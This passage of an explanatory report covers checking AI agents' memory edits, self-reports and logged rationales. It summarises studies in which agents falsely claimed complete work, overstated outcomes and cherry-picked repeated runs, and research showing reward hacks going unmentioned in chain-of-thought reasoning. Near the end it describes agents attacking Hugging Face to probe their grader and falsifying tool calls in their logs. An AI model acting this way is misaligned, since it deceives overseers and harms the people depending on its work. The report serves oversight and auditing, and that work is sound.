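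Memories influenced by a bad entry can also remain after that entry is gone. In *Layered Mutability*, a 2026 paper on agents that modify themselves, researchers changed an agent's description of itself, let it accumulate 50 memories, and then restored the original description. The agent's answers stayed almost as far from its original ones as before the restoration. The 50 memories may explain this, but their separate effect is hard to measure because changing the description had already altered most of the wording of its answers before any memories accumulated.

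**The agent rewrites the edit.** An agent that tidies its own notes can merge the manager's correction with older evidence for the wrong rule. An agent asked to make the correction itself may also add the new fact without removing the old one. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) tested such requests in 100 scenarios. In each, a user asked the agent in conversation to change one fact and delete another. An edit counted as successful only if the agent had known the old fact and afterwards gave only the new answer, including for other facts that depended on it. An answer that mentioned both the old and new values failed. The test doesn't cover edits that people make by hand. Memory systems with strong scores on ordinary tasks could still score poorly on user control, the group of measures that includes this test. An operator who asks an agent to change its memory should therefore check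 the file afterwards.

A system that accepts corrections in conversation also has to reject false ones. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (Ding and Wu, 2026) tested six memory systems on 56 short histories. Some histories contained a valid update, and others contained rumours or unreliable claims that should have changed nothing. Overall accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 88.4%. Ding and Wu scored accepting valid updates and rejecting unreliable claims separately, because a system that overwrites too much can have the same overall accuracy as one that updates too little.

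**A search may miss an edited memory** because the new wording resembles different requests. If the manager replaces the old line with "two people must sign off", a search for "deploy" may no longer find it. Meng and colleagues also found cases in which rephrasing a request without changing its meaning changed which memories the search returned, so one successful test with a single phrasing is not enough.

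**The model may ignore the edit.** *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) altered the past experience given to agents and checked whether their behaviour changed. The agents reliably depended on full records of earlier tasks but often overlooked or misread condensed summaries. The paper attributes this to summaries that were not specific enough, biases in how the models processed them, and some tasks that the models could do from training alone.

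This seems to conflict with the compliance trap, where agents followed short passages about two-thirds of the time. The most likely explanation is that those passages named particular actions on particular pages, while an agent given a general lesson has to work out what to do. The release manager should therefore write "before a deploy, count the approvals and stop if there are fewer than two" rather than "be careful with approvals".

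### What to check after an edit

The operator should start by testing the edit in a fresh session. *Memory, Know Your PLACE* (2026) warns that an agent can answer correctly from the surrounding conversation while an obsolete record remains active in its memory. If the manager has just explained the two-reviewer rule in the chat, a correct answer in that chat is little evidence of what the agent will do in the next session.

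In the fresh session, the manager can use a test environment to ask for a deploy that has only one approval, which the old rule allows and the new one forbids. The manager should watch whether the agent deploys, since an agent can recite the new rule and still not follow it. The manager can then try the other two requests from the table at the start of this section to see whether the edit has affected anything else.

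If the agent still deploys, a record of what retrieval returned helps to find the cause:

| What the manager finds | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old line reached the agent | An old copy or an outdated index | Search every store and rebuild the index |
| Both lines reached the agent | A surviving duplicate | Remove the old line |
| Neither line reached the agent | Retrieval missed the correction | Reword it or move it to the instruction file |
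| Only the new line reached the agent | The model ignored it | Make it more specific or enforce it in the deploy tool |
| The new line is gone from the file | The agent rewrote it | Restore it and make it read-only |

Some products hide the retrieval step. For these products, Meng and colleagues could detect failures from the final answers but couldn't tell whether the agent had received the wrong memory or misused the right one.

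The number of tests matters as well. An agent that ignores the correction one time in ten will still pass all of ten independent tests about 35% of the time, and all of 30 tests about 4% of the time. The manager should vary the phrasing between tests and repeat a few of them whenever the agent reorganises its memory or the company switches to another model.

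## Whether an agent's reports match its actions

The engineer in session 15 had only the release agent's final message to go on: "The new billing version is live. Review approved." A self-report like this can mislead in three ways:

- **Omission:** the report leaves out something the agent did, such as restarting the payment server during the deploy.
- **False action claim:** the report describes an action that never happened, such as "ran the tests" when no test command ran.
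- **Unsupported outcome claim:** the report describes a result that no check established, such as "billing works in all four regions" after a check in one.

The agent reported the outcome "Review approved" without enough evidence. It had queried the approvals, but the result, 1, didn't establish that the review met company policy.

A reader can check a report for omissions and false action claims fairly directly against the execution log, because both concern events, which the log lists. The reader can find omissions by crossing off each log entry that the report mentions, and false claims by looking for each reported action in the log. Both comparisons work only if the log is complete.

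An agent may report an outcome, such as that a billing program works, but the log contains only the checks the agent ran. Someone still has to judge whether those checks cover the claim. Twelve passing tests don't show that the program works for customers with unpaid invoices if none of the tests included such a customer.

### How much of the work a report mentions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* measured omission in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding-agent sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and about 83% of the sessions come from Claude Code. For each session, the study compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final message. Prose and tool calls can't be compared directly, so it converted all three into sequences built from six action types. The four relevant here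 are READ, WRITE, EXECUTE (running commands or tests) and NETWORK (fetching something from elsewhere).

A small language model split each report into separate claims. If a claim named a file or command, simple rules matched it to the log, and a model handled most of the rest. Omission is the share of log entries that no claim matched:

Om(L, R) = 1 − (entries in L that a claim in R matches) / |L|

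where L is the log, R the report and |L| the number of log entries.

Suppose an engineer asks the release agent to change a timeout setting in the billing program. The session leaves these records:

| Record | Content | Sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan P | Read the settings, change the timeout, run the tests | READ, WRITE, EXECUTE |
| Log L | Read the settings, read the test guide, change the timeout, download a test package | READ, READ, WRITE, NETWORK |
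| Report R | "Changed the timeout and ran the tests" | WRITE, EXECUTE |

The report mentions one of the four logged actions, so its omission score is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. It also describes a test run that never happened, but this doesn't affect the score, which counts only logged actions.

In the 5,115 sessions that had both a usable report and a log, the average report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

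The study also gave a model nothing but the report and asked it to list the types of action in the session. Compared with the real logs, these lists had an average F1 score of 0.202. The study interprets this as a reader recovering about a fifth of the log, but F1 doesn't measure that. For a list of x items, a log of n entries and m matches,

F1 = 2m / (x + n)

so a short list scores badly even if every item is right. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. A perfect four-item list would score 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13. Much of the low score therefore reflects how short reports are, and it says little about whether they are misleading.

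The same objection applies to the omission figure. A summary has to leave out most actions, and the study acknowledges that a report mentioning all of them would be as long as the log. Its method also inflates the omission score, because each claim can match at most one log entry. For example, the claim "Read through the settings files" counts as one action even if the agent opened twelve files. Four claims can match at most 4 of 59 entries, or 7%, so even a perfectly honest report of typical length would have an omission score of at least 0.93.

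An operator needs to know whether the actions missing from a report mattered. Of all the logged actions, 1,148 (0.3%) matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting whole folders. The study doesn't give the share of these commands that reports left out, which would be more useful than the overall average.

### Omissions that change what a reader would do

Some omissions would matter to any reader, such as not mentioning that part of the requested work wasn't done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested for this by asking agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to report how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted in each model's context window, so the agents had room to read everything.

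The test gave agents generous credit. A file counted as read if a single line unique to it appeared in any tool result. Even so, twelve models left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In these incomplete runs, the agents

- falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8%,
- didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and
- admitted it in 19.6%.

A short report can therefore be honest about a gap, since one sentence is enough to disclose it.

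The false claims also hid defects in the files. Smyth and colleagues had planted these defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77%, but the admission gave their users a reason to keep looking.

Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents improved coverage, but agents were no more honest about the reviews they still left incomplete. Across the six models in that experiment, 83% to 100% of those reviews did not disclose that they were incomplete.

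These rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used only five review tasks, and made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. A language model sorted the reports into the three groups, but software checked which files the agents had read.

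A write-up can mislead by omission even when every sentence in it is accurate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips to invent a new way of training language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for speed, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved no improvement.

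Both agents reported better results than this. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. This can look like progress even when the method hasn't changed, because the best of ten runs will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true mean. The transcripts show that both agents had recognised the problem, and that Fable 5 was repeating runs only in the hope of a luckier result. Its write-up gave the repeated runs no more than a brief mention, which covered only some of the measures, and Sol's left them out.

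Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably learned the human method from its training data. It based its method on a partial version of the human one without saying so, though its work log shows that it had searched the starting code for the human method's name.

A tool that checked each sentence of these write-ups against the log might have found few errors. A reader would notice the omissions only by starting from the log and asking why there were so many similar runs.

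### Reports that resemble the plan more than the work

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also examined what happens to reports when agents depart from their plans. Its measures use the longest common subsequence, LCS, which is the longest series of actions that appears in the same order in two sequences, with or without other actions in between. Divergence is the share of the plan that falls outside this series:

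Div(P, L) = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

In the timeout example, the plan and the log share two steps, READ and WRITE. The agent never carried out one of its three planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

A second measure, repair, compares how well the report fits the plan with how well it fits the log:

Rep = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Both steps in the timeout report appear in the plan, but only WRITE appears in the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive score means the report resembles the plan more than the work. Here, the agent reported running tests that it had planned to run but didn't.

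Agents often departed from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, average divergence was 0.357, and agents never carried out about 28% of their planned steps. These departures alone did not indicate bad work, since developers were just as likely to change an agent's code when it had followed its plan.

The median repair score was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan over the log. But repair scores tended to be higher the further agents departed from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. The typical report shifted from being closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly to being closer to the plan when they departed furthest from it.

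Part of this trend follows from the formulas. Repair can be above zero only when the agent departs from its plan, because if the agent carries out the whole plan in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log. Even when the agent departs from the plan, a report that listed only real actions in the right order would score zero or less. The drift toward the plan is therefore a real finding, but the correlation probably overstates its strength.

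The six action types are also too broad to catch some errors. A report that named the wrong test would still match any EXECUTE entry. The study can't show why reports differ from the agent's actions. Training may favour coherent accounts, or the model may use the plan as a template for its summary. Either way, a report that matches the plan point by point is weak evidence that the agent followed the plan.

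### A model judge that favoured the agent

The study also had a model judge whether the log supported each claim that the simple rules couldn't place. By this count, 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. To check the judge, a person coded 99 of its claims by hand without seeing its verdicts:

| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Hand coding: supported** | 29 | 7 |
| **Hand coding: unsupported** | 37 | 26 |

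They agreed on 55 claims, or 55.6%. Two coders who assigned the same numbers of verdicts at random would agree 45.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) = 0.185

The judge's agreement with the person is too low for its verdicts to be usable. Most of its errors favoured the agent, since it accepted 37 claims that the person rejected and rejected only 7 that the person accepted. The study therefore reports the 35.3% but draws no conclusion from it. These errors suggest that the true share is higher, but a check of 99 claims can't establish by how much.

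The judge also supplied some of the matches used to calculate the omission figure. Its leniency matters less there, because wrongly accepted matches can only make that figure too low.

Two of the hand-coded claims show what the judge had to decide. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of test files without running any tests. In another, it reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project) but had only looked at existing work. A company that plans to have one model check another's reports should first try the checking model on examples like these that people have already judged.

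### Real checks that don't support the claim

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with the judge by having people read the reports. One researcher compared 435 SWE-chat reports with the records of the work, and another verified the results. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and 100 of those reports had two or more. They didn't count claims that the records couldn't settle, so the true share may be higher.

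Yang and colleagues analysed 339 other claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. The agent had overstated its success in 69% of them and misdescribed which actions it took or when in only 4%. Unsupported claims about outcomes therefore seem to be a much bigger problem than invented actions. The sample may exaggerate the difference, since users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a command that never ran.

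Many of the overstated claims came with a genuine check:

- An agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but for an older version. The new one hadn't started.
- An agent tested whether a plugin would start, using a stand-in for the program it belonged to. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally. It hung on the user's next attempt.
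- An agent filtered the output of a code checker down to a line about 236 checked files and reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had run, not that it had found no errors, and a later check found one.

Each log contains a true entry that seems to support the claim. The release agent could easily make the first mistake. An engineer who opened the log to verify "billing is healthy" would find a passing health check, and would notice the problem only by also comparing version numbers.

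A wrong report can also end up in the agent's other records. In one case, an agent reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10, and the project's status file had the same wrong number. The number had to be corrected in the file as well as in the conversation, because a later session would have read the file.

The 37% includes minor errors, such as a wrong count that affects nothing else. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a much stricter definition. Its model judge looked for severe overselling, meaning cases that were blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. The judge found them in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Zhang's own research organisation, Transluce. The two SWE-chat figures are compatible, so an operator can expect errors in a large share of reports and severe misrepresentation in a small share.

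Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records, although with so few reports, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 13%. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program worked on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

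### What developers report about their own models

AI companies now test for false completion claims and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, reports that the model is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. But it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When an operator tells it to lie, it complies more often if the harm seems low. An operator who tells an agent to keep its reports positive could therefore make them less accurate.

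An earlier card, for Fable 5, apparently contains a more specific test. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency's blog, Anthropic asked models to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5.

Fable 5 did much worse in the file-review test by Smyth and colleagues, where it described 39 of its 53 incomplete reviews (74%) as complete. The likely reason is that skipped files are harder to notice than failing tests. Failing tests are plainly visible in the session the model has to summarise, but a skipped file produces no error message, so the agent has to compare its work with the request to notice the gap. A model's good score on reporting failing tests is therefore limited evidence that it will report skipped files.

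According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. To address this, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Three later models, all versions of GPT-5.6, still falsely claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete runs. The training didn't solve the problem, but nobody tested the same models without it, so it may still have reduced false claims.

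### Linking each claim to its evidence

Some tools try to make reports easier to check by connecting each claim to the part of the log that supports it. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes one that runs alongside a coding agent. It first copies the messages, tool calls and results. A model then groups these into units of work, such as a command with its output, and into phases, such as inspecting, editing or validating. Finally, it adds labelled links, such as "checked by" from a change to a test, or "supports" from a test result to a claim in the final report.

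A reader can follow these links backwards. In session 15, "Review approved" would have led to the approval query, which returned 1. The engineer would have seen that number without searching the log and could have compared it with the handbook.

The links deserve less trust than the copied records, because ordinary software extracts the records, while the links are a model's interpretation, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The live capture can miss tool calls, so LEDGER keeps the agent's full transcript as the authoritative source. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two sessions, too few to show how often its links are right.

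*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* suggests linking each claim about an action to the tool call that performed it, and each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. A tool could then flag any outcome claim that has no verifying action. This would catch "All tests pass" in a session without a test run, but not "deployed and healthy" in the case above, because there was a health check to link to.

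To catch that error, a tool has to judge whether the evidence fits the claim. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, compares each claim with the records and looks for the patterns they had found in admitted errors. They tested it on 2,356 claims that people had already labelled, alongside a plain request to the same model to find unfaithful claims:

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
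|---|---|---|
| Share of unfaithful claims it caught | 87% | 60% |
| Share of its alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |

FaithDetector, for example, flagged an agent's claim that a list had "infinite scroll", because the user had to press a button to load more entries. It missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and some of its alarms were excessive. In one case, it flagged that nobody had confirmed that a file existed, although a successful installation normally creates that file. Yang and colleagues also wrote the labels, and they caution that the labels and the detector may share errors.

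They warn that agents trained with such a detector might learn to write reports that evade it. An agent could also avoid false claims by making vaguer ones or leaving things out. They therefore suggest scoring three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one that hedges too much, to check that only the accurate one scores well.

Both tools start from the claims in a report, so neither is well suited to finding what the report leaves out. Listing every logged action that the agent didn't mention would produce about 55 entries for a typical SWE-chat session, too many for most people to read. A harness could shorten the list by showing only commands that deleted data, sent messages or changed a live system, whether or not the agent mentioned them. For work that should cover a known set of items, such as files to review or regions to update, it could also list the items that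 no tool call touched.

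## Whether logged reasons explain the agent's choices

An execution log can show whether the release agent ran its tests before a deploy, but not whether the result influenced its decision. To judge that, a reader usually has only the rationale, which is the reason the agent wrote down. A rationale can be entirely true and still not explain why the agent made the choice.

Suppose an engineer asks the agent to deploy a new version of the billing program and adds that a large customer is waiting for it. The agent runs the tests, they all pass, and it writes "All tests passed, so this version is safe to deploy" before deploying. This rationale is plausible, because a careful engineer might give the same reason. It is also consistent with the action, because passing tests favour deploying. But if the agent would have deployed anyway because of the waiting customer, the rationale isn't faithful,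 because it leaves out what actually drove the choice.

| Situation | Agent that relies on the tests | Agent that relies on the customer's urgency |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass, customer waiting | Deploys | Deploys |
| Tests fail, customer waiting | Stops | Deploys |
| Tests pass, no customer mentioned | Deploys | Asks whether to go ahead |

In session 40, the first row, both agents deploy and could write the same one-sentence rationale. After reading fifty such rationales, an operator might let the agent deploy unsupervised, believing that it never releases a version with failing tests.

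A faithful rationale can also give a bad reason. The rationale from session 15, "One approval is present, which is sufficient", was wrong about company policy but was probably the agent's actual reason for deploying. It didn't mention that the agent got the idea from the line in deploys.md, but it would still have been the most useful sentence in the work log for anyone trying to find the mistake.

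### Changing the cited reason

The most direct test of a rationale is to rerun the situation with only the cited fact changed. Agents vary from run to run, so the tester has to compare how often they act:

effect = P(deploy | tests pass) − P(deploy | tests fail)

An effect near 1 means the decision depends on the tests, while an effect near 0 means it doesn't, at least in this situation.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studies how agents in a group influence one another, but two pairs of its scenarios also work as tests of this kind. A small Llama model played a security analyst deciding whether to escalate or dismiss an alert about a data transfer. In one pair, a written policy forbade dismissal if a required record was missing. The model's probability of dismissing the alert was below 0.002 when the approval record was missing and about 0.97 when the paperwork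 was complete. A rationale that cited the paperwork would have named something that affected the decision, but the two versions also differed in whether anyone had verified the transfer, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the record.

In the other pair, no explicit rule settled the matter, and the only difference was whether a minor log line was missing or had arrived late and matched the other records. These are the probabilities of dismissal:

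| Order of the two options | Log line missing | Log line arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate listed first | 0.402 | 0.317 |
| Dismiss listed first | 0.374 | 0.374 |

The log line should have made dismissal more likely. Instead, it made dismissal less likely when the options were listed in one order and had almost no effect when they were listed in the other. "The missing record has arrived" would therefore have been a plausible but unfaithful reason for dismissing the alert. The figures are single measurements without error estimates, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

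This test can reject a true reason or accept a false one. Suppose the release agent holds back a version "because the tests failed" when an approval is also missing. If the tester makes the tests pass, the agent still holds back, although the failed tests were a real reason. The agent might also stop because a failing test prints an alarming error message, rather than because of the failure itself. Making the tests pass removes the message too, so the logged reason could wrongly appear to be confirmed.

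### Planting an influence

Another test adds something that should not affect the choice, confirms that it does, and then looks for it in the stated reasons. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. Across the different influences the researchers tested, accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. How much the answers depended on that reasoning varied widely between tasks.

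Those models predate the ones that companies train to reason at length before answering, but such training did not remove the problem. In 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reported results for two reasoning models that are now old. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a planted hint, it acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so about 39% of the time.

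A tester could plant a comment by a senior engineer, "I'd ship this today", in half of the release agent's sessions. If the agent deployed more often with the comment but never cited it, its rationales would be unfaithful in those cases. The tester has to be sure that the comment caused the difference, because the agent's decisions can also vary by chance, and a rationale can rightly omit a comment that had no effect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for such noise that OpenAI researchers added when they released their tests.

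A failed test of this kind is strong evidence that the rationale is incomplete, because the tester knows what it left out. A rationale that passes may still omit influences the tester didn't think of, and its mention of the comment doesn't show how much weight the comment had.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about why a model gave an answer (influence) from questions about which steps it took (process). A text can be good evidence about one and poor evidence about the other. The release agent might have to write out its working to schedule deploys in twelve regions without clashes. A reader could check every step of the schedule and still not learn why the agent put North first.

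### Reasons produced after the action

Readers can compare a stated intention with the next action using only the log. If the agent writes "I will run the tests first" and then deploys without running them, the stated intention didn't govern its behaviour. Formats such as the Agent Execution Record, which stores an intent for each step, make this comparison easy. But a match between intention and action proves little, since the rationale in session 40 would pass this check whichever agent wrote it.

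The software around a model can even create the agreement between a logged reason and an action. In Magistrali and Shani's experiment, each agent replied with an answer followed by a one-sentence reason. The software calculated the probability of each option from the model's output and drew the action at random from those probabilities, rather than simply carrying out the answer. A model that leaned towards dismissing an alert would therefore sometimes escalate it. When the action contradicted the reason, the software discarded the reason and, if other agents were going to read one, asked the model for a new reason that fit the action.

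| | Reasons visible to other agents | Reasons hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 92,874 | 51,482 |
| Action contradicted the original reason | 27.2% | 3.3% |
| Model wrote a new reason to fit the action | 11.0% | 0% |
| Reason left empty | 16.2% | 3.3% |

When reasons were visible, 83.8% of decisions ended up with one, and about 13% of those reasons were replacements. A replacement can't have caused the action, because the action already existed. A consistency check would find few problems in these records, because the procedure had removed the mismatches. The unchanged reasons may not have caused the actions either, because the required format put the answer before the reason. Magistrali and Shani caution that a generated rationale is not evidence of the model's internal reasoning.

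Most harnesses carry out the tool call the model proposed, so they shouldn't produce mismatches nearly this often. But a harness that requires a reason for every action, and prompts the model again when the reason is missing or doesn't fit, would create replacement reasons in the same way. So the log should keep the rejected reason and record whether the model wrote each reason before or after the action.

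### Raw reasoning, summaries and rationales

People use "the agent's reasoning" for three different texts:

- **Raw reasoning**, or chain of thought, is what a model generates before its answer or tool call. The model can use it as working notes, so it can affect what comes next.
- **A provider's summary** is a shorter version that a model writes for the customer.
- **A logged rationale** is a sentence the agent writes for a reader, often in a field that the harness supplies.

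Operators often can't see the raw reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists what providers made available in May 2026. Anthropic could return the full text, a summary or nothing, and its Fable and Mythos models returned nothing by default. OpenAI returned summaries and a count of the hidden tokens. A summary can omit a decisive phrase, as the release agent's memory omitted "until Monday". A logged rationale is a new piece of writing and may have little to do with the raw reasoning. Most recent research concerns raw reasoning, so its results don't apply directly to an operator's work log.

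*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended reading models' raw reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but warned that its usefulness might not last. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading the reasoning can work far better than looking only at actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI also found that models were poor at reshaping their reasoning when instructed to, which made deliberate concealment less likely.

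The outlook has since worsened. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, examines how each stage of a model's development affects two abilities. The first is solving problems without written reasoning, which improves when the underlying model gets better at predicting text and with some changes to its architecture. The second is controlling what the written reasoning contains, which can improve with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text that other models wrote. Wang, Low and colleagues call these abilities imperfect proxies, and neither shows that a model is hiding anything. But both weaken the case for treating the written reasoning as a full account. For example, a model that can solve a problem without writing has less need to write down its real reasons. Wang, Low and colleagues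 expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the same trend in the institute's own tests of models before release.

Training that acts on the reasoning text itself can more directly make that text a less reliable account of the agent's choices. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a result from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run that put pressure on the reasoning text and wasn't part of any released model, the share of reward hacks (ways to score well without doing the task properly) that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without that pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

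The change makes clean-looking reasoning less reassuring. Suppose one solution in ten is a hack, and that honest solutions never mention hacking. Among solutions whose reasoning doesn't mention it, the share of hacks would be

0.1 × 0.112 / (0.1 × 0.112 + 0.9) = 1.2%

at the start of training and 3.9% at the end. Reading the text would still help, since a reader who ignored it would face 10%.

Grading a model's reasoning during training doesn't always make the model harder to monitor. OpenAI did this accidentally with some of its models and found no clear loss of monitorability. An outside reviewer judged in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying those models.

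Training may also make written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative, and it increased the consistency between reasoning and output. However, text can predict an action without explaining it, as when an agent writes "I will now deploy" and then deploys without giving a reason.

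### Explanations built from the log

Instead of asking the agent for its reasons, an operator can have separate software build an explanation from the execution log. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, present a method that first splits the user's goal into requirements that a reader could check one at a time. At each step, it then asks three questions about a requirement r:

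- Does the agent's next action treat r as met? (β)
- Does the agent's own text, such as a reflection or the input to a tool, support r? (ε_int)
- Do results from outside the agent, such as a tool's output, support r? (ε_ext)

A language model proposes the answers, and ordinary software rejects any "yes" that doesn't point to a suitable entry in the log. The three answers determine a label:

γ(r) = f(β, ε_int, ε_ext)

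If the agent acts as though a requirement is met and nothing supports that, the label is "ungrounded". If a tool's output shows that the requirement is met but the agent acts as though it isn't, the label is "missed external evidence". The same language model then turns the labelled steps into a readable account.

For session 15, the requirement would be "obtain the required approvals". The agent then deployed, and its own text supported doing so, but a query result of 1 doesn't establish that one approval was enough. The label would be "self grounded", which Vineis and colleagues count as agreement between behaviour and evidence. A careful reader would at least see that only the agent's own text supported the deployment. If the agent had opened deploys.md with a tool, the faulty line could have counted as outside evidence.

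Vineis and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it matches the log, even if it doesn't identify what caused the choice. In session 40, for example, the requirement "tests pass" would get the best label, "fully grounded", even if the agent would have deployed without it. Vineis and colleagues also note that the method can explain only what the log contains.

Within that limit, the structure helps a great deal. The method processed 548 logs from three agents that answered research questions. For 32 of these logs, a person filled in the same structured form by hand. The method recovered 81.6% of the person's entries on average, while the same small model recovered 6.1% when asked to fill in the whole form at once. The second figure is so low partly because a single wrong detail made an entry count as an error. The method did worst, at 64.4%, on logs that contained mostly an agent's reasoning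 and no explicit calls to outside tools.

Simply asking a model to explain a log can produce a convincing but poor explanation. People rated 22% of 23 such explanations positively overall, while a model acting as judge approved 83% of them. An operator who had one model explain the log and another check the explanation could easily accept a poor one.

### Inferring motives after an incident

Investigators often have to infer an agent's motives without being able to rerun anything. After a group of OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the attack "seemed primarily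 motivated by" a wish to understand the software that scored the agents' tasks, rather than to steal the answers.

The word "seemed" reflects how they reached that conclusion. They had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, far more than an ordinary customer would receive, and the messages the agents had sent one another. They could therefore compare what the agents wrote while working with what the agents told each other and did next. But they had no access to the main model involved, so they couldn't change a suspected motive and see whether the behaviour changed.

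The records also had faults. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. In about 7% of them, agents had falsified some tool calls, so the log showed a different command from the one that had run. The falsified calls found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents made little effort to alter their raw reasoning. In this case, the reasoning was therefore in one respect more reliable evidence than the record of actions, which is normally more trustworthy.

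Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues relied on other AI agents to read them. These reviewing agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues worry that this may have made their account of the original agents' reasoning too charitable. They also couldn't rule out deliberate deception by the reviewing agents, because these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They are less sure of their account than they would be for an incident small enough to study by hand.

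### The comparison with medical notes

One defence of logged reasons compares them to medical notes, which hospitals couldn't work without, even though doctors often write them after the fact, leave things out and have insurers or lawyers in mind. Research on raw reasoning supports a version of this defence. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, argues that for most practical purposes a text doesn't have to be faithful, as long as a reader can use it to predict the property of interest, such as whether the agent is misbehaving. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats reading the reasoning as one of several complementary layers of protection.

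The defence is convincing when a rationale helps someone find a mistake. An engineer who reads "One approval is present, which is sufficient" can check it against the handbook, and the check is worthwhile whether or not that reasoning led the agent to deploy. Medical notes are similarly useful because another doctor can compare them with laboratory results that the note-writer didn't produce. An agent's execution log can provide the same independent check on its rationale.

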